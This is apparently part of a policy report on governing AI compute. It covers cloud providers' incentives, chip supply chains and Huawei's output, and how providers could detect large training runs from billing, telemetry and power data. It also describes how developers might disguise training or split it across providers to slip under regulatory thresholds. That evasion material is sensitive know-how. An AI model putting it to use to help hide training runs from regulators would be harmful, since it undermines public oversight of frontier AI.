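Google supplies Anthropic with chips, has invested in it (24/7 Wall St., 2026), and competes with it through its Gemini models. SpaceX rents computing capacity to both Anthropic and Google while its own laboratory develops Grok. Epoch lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, so Anthropic now rents part of the Memphis complex where xAI trained Grok 4.

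A provider that owns shares in a customer would lose rent and some of the value of its shares by cutting that customer off, so it has good reason to accept the customer's explanation in a doubtful case. A provider that competes with its customer is tempted to do the opposite, and could use a safety rule as an excuse to delay the customer's model. It could also learn from the customer's chip-hours when the next model is coming. Customers know this and will ask for contracts that stop the provider from looking closely at what they run. Such terms would also make it harder for the provider to check anything on a government's behalf.

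Anthropic gets its compute from at least four providers: Amazon, Google, Fluidstack and SpaceX. None of them could end its training alone, although moving a run from one company's chips to another's takes a lot of engineering. A government that wanted to stop a developer like this would need to bind all of its providers at once, and could not leave the decision to a company with a financial stake in the outcome. This applies less to a start-up with one compute contract and no famous investors.

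### The supply chain behind the chips

Rules on renting compute don't apply to xAI when it trains on chips it owns. But xAI had to buy those chips, and the companies that made them had even fewer suppliers to choose from than a developer has cloud providers.

Nvidia designs AI chips, and companies such as Google and Amazon design chips for their own use. TSMC prints the designs onto silicon wafers in Taiwan and needs ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines for the finest features. A factory then places the finished processor next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. The leading HBM suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

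The effect of a restriction depends on which of these stages it targets. A limit on Nvidia's sales would not affect Google's TPUs, which make up three quarters of its capacity. A limit on what TSMC may make for Google, or on the memory Google may buy, would affect them too. The United States cannot impose such limits entirely alone, since TSMC, ASML, SK Hynix and Samsung are all foreign companies. It has partly overcome this by claiming authority over chips that foreign factories make with American equipment.

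Upstream restrictions affect only new chips, but they can still shrink a buyer's share of the world's AI computing power quickly because the supply is growing so fast. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth is steady, about 60% of all the capacity ever sold is less than a year old, and a buyer that held 10% of the world's AI computing power and could get no more would hold 4% a year later.

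The restrictions are also imprecise, because a supplier that sells a chip doesn't know whether the buyer will use it to train a dangerous model or to recommend videos. Smugglers evade them too. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even so, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

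### How much China can make

How long the upstream chokepoint lasts depends largely on Chinese chipmakers, the most important of which is Huawei. In a September 2026 study, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as the year before. Those chips would amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's 5.9 million chips. By this measure, Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch's range.

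Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has on average about a seventh of the computing power. Its best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's four-year-old H100. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, has no EUV machines, so it prints fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with older equipment, which is slow and spoils more chips. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as TSMC's. Huawei's software is also much less mature, so the gap in practice is probably wider. Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips for training when they can get them.

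Memory is currently Huawei's main constraint. Chinese firms stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before an American ban took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects that stock to run out in 2026. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year, only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Another 430,000 use the stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025, about 80,000 use other smuggled memory, and the remaining 750,000 use a slower type. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would reach about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or around 1% of Nvidia's.

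That last figure is too low as a forecast because it leaves out smuggling and the slower memory that goes into half of this year's chips. But smuggling would have to reach an implausible scale to change the figure much. Epoch calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its domestic suppliers could provide in 2028, it would still produce only 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

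Prices also suggest that Huawei can't meet demand. Prices of Chinese AI chips rose by 20% to 50% in two months, according to a September 2026 Reuters report in CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026). Huawei now asks more than 250,000 yuan, about $37,000, for the version of the Ascend 950 with faster memory. Epoch had assumed a price of $20,000 when it estimated that Nvidia's B300 offered 3.4 times as much computing per dollar. With the Ascend at $37,000, the B300 offers more than six times as much, if it still costs $40,000.

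Chinese companies are buying domestic chips anyway. In June 2026, Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* described Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon as set to dominate the Chinese market for AI servers. Huang has said that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market has fallen to zero, and Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports. The American ban created this market for Huawei, and the sales will pay for more factories. Beijing has enlarged the market by privately telling companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*.

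The same report includes a more hopeful view of Chinese chips than Epoch's, from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. He told investors that domestic chips are only two years behind American ones and that the real problem is how many SMIC and other manufacturers can make. He expects that shortage to last through 2028 and to ease considerably within about five years. Chinese manufacturers plan to raise their monthly output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030. Liang has good reason to sound confident in front of investors, but he agrees with Epoch that volume is the constraint for now. They differ mainly over how far each chip lags behind its American counterparts. Epoch expects a gap of three to four years until at least 2030.

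In Epoch's optimistic case, which assumes a very large expansion of Chinese memory production, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is at most 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but more than half of what Nvidia is making in 2026. Replacing ASML's machines would take longer, at ten years or more according to analysts in the Wall Street Journal's report.

The US government could also end China's shortage sooner by allowing more exports. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The Council also concluded that Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output by 2027 even if it made a hundred times as many chips. By Epoch's newer figures, however, a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be nearly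 four times Nvidia's, which is hard to reconcile with the Council's conclusion.

A country can lag far behind in total output and still have enough chips for one large run. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, runs on its own Ascend chips and has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, and Horinger needs about two and a half times as much power for the same compute. But if Huawei could link the whole site and use its chips as efficiently as a good team uses H100s, it could complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP there in about six months. Both conditions are hard to meet, and the site's operational buildings are in two separate zones. The chip shortage therefore limits how many such runs China can do, and how soon after the American ones, more than it prevents a single run at the scale of 2025.

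## How could a cloud provider recognise a large training run and stop it?

A company that rents out AI chips knows from its invoices which customers have enough of them for a large training run. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles a government could give the provider to build on this knowledge. As a securer, the provider protects the customer's model from theft. As a record keeper, it stores data on who used which chips and for how long. As a verifier, it checks who the customer is and whether the chips are doing what the customer said they would. As an enforcer, it restricts or ends the service if the customer breaks the rules. Airlines already do something similar when they check passengers' identities and refuse to let some of them board.

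Suppose Aldermoor, a fictional company, asks a provider for 20,000 H100s for four months and says it wants to run a customer-service chatbot. At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $115 million. Heim and colleagues listed what a provider could know about such a customer, based on published privacy policies and interviews with providers.

| Information | Do providers already collect it? | Can the customer falsify or disguise it? |
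|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, at a cost in performance |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, at a cost in performance |
| Code, training data, settings | No | The provider normally can't see it |

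### Identity, security and the invoice

The provider would start by checking that Aldermoor is a real company, using documents it already requests from business customers. It would also have to find out who ultimately owns Aldermoor, which is harder. Banks do this for risky clients and sometimes commission an intelligence report on the owners. These checks intrude little on personal privacy, because the customer is a company and privacy law mainly protects individuals. Aldermoor's investors may still object to revealing what they are funding to a provider that competes with them.

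Once Aldermoor starts using the machines, the provider secures the building, the network and the machines' basic software, while Aldermoor secures its own accounts and programs. Heim and colleagues think this division of labour, done well, keeps out most opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not hackers working for a state. Security matters for controlling training runs because someone who steals a finished model doesn't need to train one.

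The provider can then calculate the most computing that Aldermoor could do. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting, and the simplest version uses only billing data:

maximum FLOP = chips × hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second per chip

Renting 20,000 chips for 120 days gives 57.6 million chip-hours. At the H100's sixteen-bit peak of about 990 trillion operations a second, the chips could do at most 2 × 10^26 FLOP, or twice that with eight-bit arithmetic. If Aldermoor got 40% of the sixteen-bit peak, it would do about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, some 25 times as much as DeepSeek-V3 took. Suppose a rule applies to training runs above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in a US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025. Aldermoor's likely total is just below that threshold, although its maximum is above it. Renting the same chips for another 25 days would bring the likely total up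 to the threshold.

A provider can narrow this range by reading counters on the chips that record how many operations they perform, or by measuring traffic to the chips' memory. Many providers already collect some of this data, and Heim and colleagues expect that collecting it for a regulator would require little change to providers' policies on customer data. They also want providers to record both the rate and the total amount of computing, because a developer might move to another provider partway through a run. Neither figure reveals any code, but both would interest a provider that competes with Aldermoor.

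The invoice alone cannot show whether Aldermoor did one large training run, a hundred small ones or none at all.

### Telling training from ordinary use

Aldermoor's order makes the chatbot story doubtful. A company can serve a chatbot from many copies of a model, each on a small group of chips, and the groups hardly need to communicate, but Aldermoor has asked for all 20,000 chips on one fast network. If Aldermoor is training a model, the provider should also see heavy traffic between servers and very little to or from the internet. Power use is another clue because, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a training run keeps thousands of chips at or near their rated power for days or months, whereas the load from running models varies at random.

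Inferring the type of work from signals like these is called workload classification. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider first record the signals that known jobs produce on its own clusters, and use these records to set limits or train a classifier. The provider would then ask each large customer to declare what it is doing, compare the declaration with the signals, and have staff follow up unclear cases. The researchers warned in 2024 that the results of published tests might not hold on commercial clusters, and that even a 5% error rate could be too high if each mistake might lead to a false report to a regulator.

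*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports the most extensive recent test. They ran 1,404 jobs, including ordinary training, chatbots, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining, on nine models of Nvidia chip. Once a second they recorded nine readings that the chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. From 30 seconds of readings, their classifier told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It missed 1.1% of the training and raised a false alarm on 3.1% of the other work.

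Even a 3% false-alarm rate matters when most customers aren't training models. If a provider has 200 customers with large clusters and ten of them are training, it would flag nearly all of the ten and about six of the others, so more than a third of its alarms would be false. The provider could reduce the errors by watching for weeks instead of 30 seconds, though this wouldn't help if a customer's unusual program is mistaken for training every time.

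Rahman and Tajdari also disguised training in about 20 ways and tested the classifier on each kind of disguise after training it on the others. Average accuracy was 95.2%, or 92.2% when they included disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier. On the hardest of these, it detected between 43% and 87% of the training. It detected at least 99.6% of disguised training on jobs spread over several chips, probably because the chips have to exchange so much data. That is encouraging for detecting frontier runs, although the largest jobs in the test used eight chips and Aldermoor has 20,000.

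These readings are only reliable if the customer can't tamper with them. A provider that manages the software on its servers can protect the readings, but some customers rent "bare metal" machines and control all the software themselves. Two other studies therefore measured power from outside the computer. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200, a newer Nvidia chip, and recorded the current ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier could distinguish training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that weren't in its training data. They then disguised the training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The classifier detected at least 99% of the training under three disguises that weren't in its training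 data, and between 48% and 88% under the fourth. An extra rule raised detection under the fourth to at least 98%, but they wrote it after seeing how that disguise worked.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether one meter on a building's power supply could detect a large training run, which would take much less equipment than a probe on every chip. In large training runs the chips compute together and then exchange results together, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. Their program follows this rhythm even as it drifts. In simulations it detected at least 96% of undisguised training from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of the periods without a large run.

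A 1% rate would mean about three false alarms a day at an honest data centre, so the researchers combined the readings over a whole day, which lowered the rate to roughly one in a thousand. Only one kind of disguise worked well among the eight they tried. Its most effective version hid 73% of the five-minute periods, but the program still caught 87% of such runs within a day. In a trial with a very small language model, training with this disguise took 93% more compute to reach the same performance. If the increase were the same at its scale, Aldermoor would have to rent its chips for nearly eight months instead of four.

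All of this comes from a model of a data centre, and nobody has tested the method on a real one. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that some innocent work has a similar rhythm, and that equipment that smooths a data centre's load on the grid could remove the rhythm. The method also can't measure how large a run is, so a regulator would have to combine it with the chip count.

More detailed measurements risk exposing confidential information. Readings taken once a second show little beyond how hard the chips are working. But Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have recovered models' architecture and parameters from physical signals, and users' text from which of a model's experts processed each token. A regulator's probe on Aldermoor's chips might therefore pick up trade secrets as well as signs of training.

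The provider would have to read Aldermoor's code to learn exactly what it is training and on what data, but providers' own terms of service usually forbid this. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" can help. Chips such as the H100 have a protected area in which a program can run and produce a signed statement about itself. Aldermoor might use such a statement to prove that it had stayed below a threshold without showing the provider anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated this for commercial training.

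### Why reinforcement learning blurs the picture

In the reinforcement learning described earlier, DeepSeek's model wrote about 5.3 million answers, and the training program used them to adjust the model's parameters. While a model is writing, the chips do the same work as when it answers a customer. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six, so if the training program uses each token once, a quarter of the operations go to writing. Writing usually takes a much larger share of the time, because the model writes tokens one at a time and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory.

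In reinforcement learning, developers can also generate the model's answers on separate chips from those that train it. A provider that looked only at the chips generating answers would correctly classify the work as running a model, but would miss that the answers go to a training program rather than to the public. Network traffic is a better clue here than power use, because the questions come from inside the cluster and new parameters arrive after each round of learning. None of the three studies lists this kind of reinforcement learning among the workloads it tested. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns more generally that training and use may become too similar for rules to rely on the distinction.

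Cloud providers bill for every chip-hour, whether the chips are generating text or updating a model's weights, so they can measure a customer's total compute without telling the two apart. A government could base its rule on that total, but the rule would also catch companies that train nothing and use many chip-hours to serve a popular product.

### Reporting a run and cutting it off

Suppose the signals don't fit a chatbot and Aldermoor can't explain why. Under Heim and colleagues' proposal, the provider would keep most records itself and give them to the government in response to a legal order, or when it had good reason to suspect a violation. A regulator might also require a report on every run above the threshold. Egan and Heim say that for this to work, the government must keep the threshold up to date, tell providers exactly what to record and report, and have enough capacity to run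 and enforce the scheme.

A provider can easily cut off a customer, since it controls the accounts, the network and the electricity. It could withhold the chips until Aldermoor shows that it has notified the government, reduce the number of chips during an investigation, or close the account. But unless it can see the code, it can't stop one forbidden model and leave the customer's other work running. At $2 per chip-hour, Aldermoor's cluster costs $960,000 a day, so a wrongful two-week suspension would deprive it of more than $13 million worth of computing. Heim and colleagues therefore want customers to have a way to appeal.

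Suspension stops the computation, but the customer keeps whatever it has already saved. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training in case something breaks. If Aldermoor keeps a copy elsewhere, it can resume training from that copy once it finds other chips.

### Renting out chips and selling them

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, asked for advice on Chinese companies' access to controlled chips through the cloud. Heim and Egan replied in December, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023), that governments can control rented chips much more precisely than sold ones. When a government licenses a sale, it can choose the first buyer and the country, but the new owner can pass the chip on or combine it with others into a large cluster. With rental, the provider can keep checking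 who the user is, and a government can tighten the rules at any time for chips already in use.

Heim and Egan concluded that the United States should let most Chinese customers keep renting computing power. They recommended identity checks above 10^26 FLOP and a ban at that scale for companies on the US Entity List, a list of organisations subject to special export restrictions. Below the threshold, providers would tell the government every six months how much computing each region was using. They argued that a complete ban would take business away from American providers and encourage China to develop its own chips, and that the government could impose one later, when it knew more about the danger.

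Waiting is risky, however, because a finished model is as hard to recall as a sold chip. If Aldermoor completes its four months, it can take the model away and run it on far fewer chips, so closing its account then achieves little. Ending the rental is useful only during the training run, so someone has to recognise the run in time, and larger clusters leave less time for that.

### Objections to relying on providers

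Most cloud customers have nothing to do with frontier AI, and checking the identity of all of them would be a nuisance and a threat to privacy. Checking only customers who rent compute above a high threshold largely solves this. Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, about 32,000 would be enough, but that is still far more than an ordinary company rents. The threshold helps small providers less, because they would have to build the same monitoring as Amazon with far fewer customers to pay for it.

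A provider may also be reluctant to investigate a customer worth $115 million. Heim and colleagues therefore argue that governments should regulate providers too, through licences, surprise inspections and protection for whistleblowers. A register of chip sales would help inspectors find clusters that providers had not declared. These measures are sensible, but they return to the government some of the work that the scheme was meant to give to providers.

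Aldermoor might be a shell company, set up to hide a developer that isn't allowed to rent the chips. Providers can afford to investigate such large customers thoroughly, and could start by asking where the $115 million came from. Heim and colleagues admit that a well-funded group could still pass these checks, and that AI makes false documents easier to produce. But a shell company hides only the customer's identity, and the provider can still see 20,000 chips on one network. A shell company is therefore less useful for evading a rule that every run above a certain size must meet safety conditions than for evading a rule about who may train.

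The hardest case is a provider in a country that doesn't want to take part. If only the United States imposes checks, customers can go elsewhere, and foreign companies already have reasons to distrust American oversight. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 the US government used a surveillance law to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. They suggest that a provider could report to the government of the customer's own country, which would share some of the information with Washington. For countries that refuse altogether, they propose a "club" whose members would sell advanced chips only to places that enforce the checks. This threat would be serious for now because China can make few advanced chips. It would also cost American chipmakers sales and lose force as Chinese production grew.

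### When the provider is unwilling or is itself the trainer

xAI trained Grok 4 on its own chips, so there was no separate provider to check the invoice. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections for companies like this. An inspector could also install power meters of the kind that Kimpson and colleagues simulated, because the company wouldn't have to supply any of the readings itself.

Chips could also report on their own use. Rahman and Tajdari explain that the chip would have to prevent the owner's software from altering its readings. It would also have to sign each message with a secret key and mark it as new, or the owner could replay old readings from a harmless job. The owner must also be unable to replace the monitoring program. Current chips produce the readings but lack some of these protections, which chipmakers would have to add.

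A simpler check would show whether a chip is still in the country to which a government allowed its export. In one design, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. This could expose smuggling, but it wouldn't show who is renting the chip or whether they are training a model.

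Chipmakers can most easily build such features into new chips. This is only a modest limitation, because sales are growing so fast that the chips sold in one year have more total computing power than all earlier chips combined. American rules on chip design would not apply to the chips that Huawei makes for Chinese developers.

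## Could a developer escape notice by dividing the run among providers or sites?

A cloud provider can add up a customer's chip-hours only on the chips it rents out. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, a run of 10^26 FLOP in six months takes about 16,000 H100s. If a developer rented 1,000 of them from each of 16 providers, the chips at each provider could do at most 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in six months, even at their sixteen-bit peak, which is far below a threshold of 10^26. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this compute structuring, by analogy with splitting payments to get around money-laundering rules.

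Dividing the order among the 16 sites is easier than training one model across them, because the sites would have to exchange data constantly over links much slower than those inside a data centre.

### Why the sites have to exchange updates

In the simplest arrangement, each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on a different share of the text. After one training step, each site has therefore calculated a slightly different correction to the parameters. The sites then average these corrections and all apply the result. Without this averaging, 16 sites would end up with 16 separate models, each trained on a sixteenth of the text.

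A correction contains one number for every parameter. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at sixteen bits per number, that is 200 gigabytes, which takes about 27 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second link. The training step itself takes perhaps 10 seconds. An 87-day run, like the example at the start, has about 750,000 such steps, so the exchanges alone would take some 38 years. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the figure at 5,000 years for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size on a typical home connection. In a modern data centre, a single link carries 400 gigabits a second or more, and a cluster has many of them.

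In 2023, Douillard and colleagues published a way around this called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training). Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps without contacting the others. It then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with and sends only the difference. The sites average the differences, apply the average to the shared starting point and begin the next round from identical copies. In the example, 500 steps take 83 minutes and the exchange still takes 27 minutes, so the chips now work about three quarters of the time.

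Compression reduces the wait further. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which each site sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, rounded to two bits each, and carries the rest over to the next round. Including the bits that record where each change belongs, the message is about 146 times smaller than one with every change at 32 bits. The 200 gigabytes in the example would shrink to less than three, which a one-gigabit link can send in 22 seconds, though each site must also fetch the other sites' messages.

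These savings make the model somewhat worse for the same amount of compute. The copies drift apart between exchanges, and the average of two good solutions can be worse than either. Robi Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, compares this to descending two parallel valleys, where the midpoint between the two positions may be on the hill that separates them. According to Epoch AI, long gaps between exchanges reduce DiLoCo's efficiency only slightly, but adding sites reduces it more. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the compute by a factor of 1.5. If the efficiency loss keeps growing at that rate, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as one.

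By the same extrapolation, a run split across 16 sites would need about 1.7 times as much compute. The developer would have to rent about 27,000 H100s instead of 16,000, or train for ten months instead of six. The actual increase may be smaller, since Rahman expects the loss from averaging to shrink as models grow. But the experiments behind that estimate used models of at most 16 billion parameters.

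### The largest decentralised runs

Several companies have trained models over the internet in this way, with machines that belong to different people.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | up to 14 approved sites with 112 H100s |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | approved participants |
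| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | about 17 sites at a time, at least 70 in all |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer chips |

The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with DiLoCo, exchanging updates every 100 steps. The model was weak, scoring 32.7% in tests by Lidin and colleagues on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. Another model they tested, Consilience, did no better than guessing. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning, with more than 800 machines taking part. Reinforcement learning suits slow links better because the machines that generate the answers can use a copy of the model that is a few updates old. The company returned to a centralised cluster for INTELLECT-3, a larger post-training run.

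Covenant-72B, from March 2026, is a much better model. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the ordinary way in 2023 on nearly twice as many tokens, but Llama 2 did better on five of the other six tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models also differ in their data and training recipes, so the scores can't isolate the effect of training over the internet.

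Each Covenant participant was expected to bring at least eight B200s, Nvidia chips that are newer and faster than the H100, so the participants were not hobbyists. Their chips computed for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, so they were working about 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues give an upload limit of 110 megabits a second, but the real connections were probably faster. At the compression they report, each site had to send about two gigabytes, which would take more than two minutes at that limit.

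Pluralis-8B is closer to the idea of volunteers training a model on their home computers. *Agora* (2026) reports that machines joined the run 669 times and left it 607 times over 40 days, and that the run was 63% as efficient as training on H100s in one place. It used about a twentieth of Covenant's compute.

0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, says it set an earlier record by training a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025. A larger model doesn't necessarily mean a larger run, and Rahman still lists Covenant as the largest published run of the DiLoCo type. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes plans for a far larger model on Covenant's network, but there appears to be no public result.

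Covenant used about a seventh as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 and a thousandth as much as Grok 4. Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while that used in frontier runs had recently grown fivefold a year. If both trends held, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch doubts that they will. It considers much larger decentralised runs technically feasible, because developers have not yet combined all the known ways to save bandwidth, but thinks gathering enough chips is the harder problem.

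Epoch AI used two older networks to estimate how many chips such projects might attract. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulates proteins and at its peak did 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second. At that speed, a network could complete about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly what GPT-4 took. Bitcoin, whose participants earn money, runs on about $30 billion of equipment, and AI hardware of that value could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From these, Epoch concludes that decentralised runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, and that growth could continue at the current rate of twentyfold a year for another three to six years. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, since at that rate even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years.

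Recent growth has also been slower than the long trend. Covenant's run was eight times the size of INTELLECT-1's and came about 15 months later. Frontier runs have grown at roughly the same pace, so on this evidence the gap has hardly narrowed.

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that a government would have to control all such computing to restrict it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats this as the strongest sceptical position, and warns that frontier runs could become hard to detect within a decade if decentralised training keeps scaling. Mueller's argument is not yet borne out for frontier runs, but it already holds for small ones. Strangers have completed a run of nearly 5 × 10^23 FLOP over the internet, and no rule that relies on watching large data centres can enforce a threshold below that.

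### What would remain visible

Renting 1,000 chips from each of 16 providers for six months, at $2 per chip-hour, would cost the developer about $8.8 million per provider, or $140 million in total. The extra compute that 16 sites require would raise the total to about $240 million. Each provider could still check its own customer's ownership and funding. It could also look for signs of training, because the 1,000 chips at each site exchange results at every step.

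Dividing the run also weakens other clues. A thousand H100s draw about 1.3 megawatts before cooling, which is unremarkable for a data centre. The compressed updates sent between sites make up little of a data centre's internet traffic. If the developer buys chips from several sellers instead of renting them, each seller has records of only its own sales.

To recognise the run, a regulator would need to compare the providers' records. For each customer, the records would need to show the ultimate owner, the number of chips, the dates, and whether the provider thought the customer was training a model. Sixteen training customers with one owner, or with different owners and one source of money, would then stand out, especially if they all started in the same week. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls detection "challenging" when providers don't share information. Competing companies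 have good reason not to share customer lists with one another, so the records would probably have to go to a government.

The regulator would also have to collect reports on much smaller customers. Each of the 16 orders is about 6 × 10^24 FLOP of useful work, nearly twice what DeepSeek-V3 took, so a reporting threshold at that level would catch them while leaving out most ordinary businesses. But a developer could divide the run more finely, and the regulator would then have to lower the threshold again and examine more innocent customers. Each further division makes the training less efficient, which limits how far this can go.

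Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that the defence against compute structuring fails if customers can disguise training as other work. The regulator could avoid this by adding up each owner's chip-hours across all providers, whatever the chips were doing, but this would flag more innocent customers.

Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, simulated a harder case for the regulator. The developer owns its chips and keeps them in sites small enough to escape the strictest registration rule in the literature, which would cover every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Assuming the developer can spend up to two years on the run, Rahman estimates that it would need about $31 million of hardware to pass 10^25 FLOP, a threshold in the European Union's AI Act, and $3.8 billion to pass 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in a Californian law. Rahman concludes that existing technical countermeasures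 are insufficient.

In the simulation, the developer would spend $3.8 billion on a model that a single data centre could match with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or GPT-4's compute. The run would breach the threshold, but it would be a very expensive way to train a model of that quality. The loss would be much smaller with larger sites, such as the 16 in the example. All these results are extrapolations, and Rahman warns that the figures become very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP.

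Rahman rates several countermeasures by how well they would work against private groups and against states. These ratings are informed judgements that nobody has tested on a real case.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, with checks on their location | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium |
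| Registration of clusters by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

A register of chips works well because a divided run needs more chips than a centralised one. However, many chips already in use would escape location checks. Whistleblower programmes need no new hardware. A developer with hundreds of sites must employ many people to install and maintain the machines, and any of them might report it. A private company would also find it hard to hide purchases worth hundreds of millions of dollars from financial investigators.

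Finding part of a run doesn't stop it. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method in which groups of chips train independently and a central program combines their updates, so training continues when some hardware fails. The paper reports models about as good as those from standard training. If one of the 16 providers closed the account of a developer using such a method, the developer would lose a sixteenth of its chips. Rahman therefore recommends that inspectors visit all the suspected sites at the same time.

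A network of strangers may include no single company that a court could order to stop. But Covenant-72B was still partly centralized. Its participants exchanged updates through storage rented from Cloudflare, an American internet company, and a validator chose whose updates to use in each round. A court order to Cloudflare might at least have interrupted the run.

### Companies and states with several large data centres

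*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates community projects from large cloud companies that spread a run over their own data centres. The companies usually do this to get enough electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that supplying five gigawatts in one place is harder than drawing the power from several counties or states. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would average more than 800 megawatts, about as much as the Abilene data centre, and would be just as easy to see from a satellite.

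Such a company can connect its sites with dedicated fibre, so it can exchange updates more often than volunteers can and lose less quality. It has little reason to use the public internet, and dividing the run doesn't hide the run. A regulator mainly needs access to the company's records and a rule that counts connected sites as one. The "linked data centers" clause in the American rule of November 2026 addresses the problem of counting connected sites.

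A state could hide a run more easily than either. It can place 1,000 chips in each of 16 government buildings, control the electricity supplier and the network, and punish anyone who talks. Foreign inspectors can enter only if it lets them. It still has to obtain the chips, and by the extrapolation above it needs 1.7 times as many as for a single site. Other governments would therefore be more likely to notice the run while the state was buying or smuggling the chips than after it had installed them. They would lose that opportunity if the state could make the chips itself.

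## How quickly does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

A developer needs fewer chips each year to train a model of the same quality, because methods and data improve. Researchers call this a rise in algorithmic efficiency and measure it by the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method reaches the same test score with half the FLOP, efficiency has doubled.

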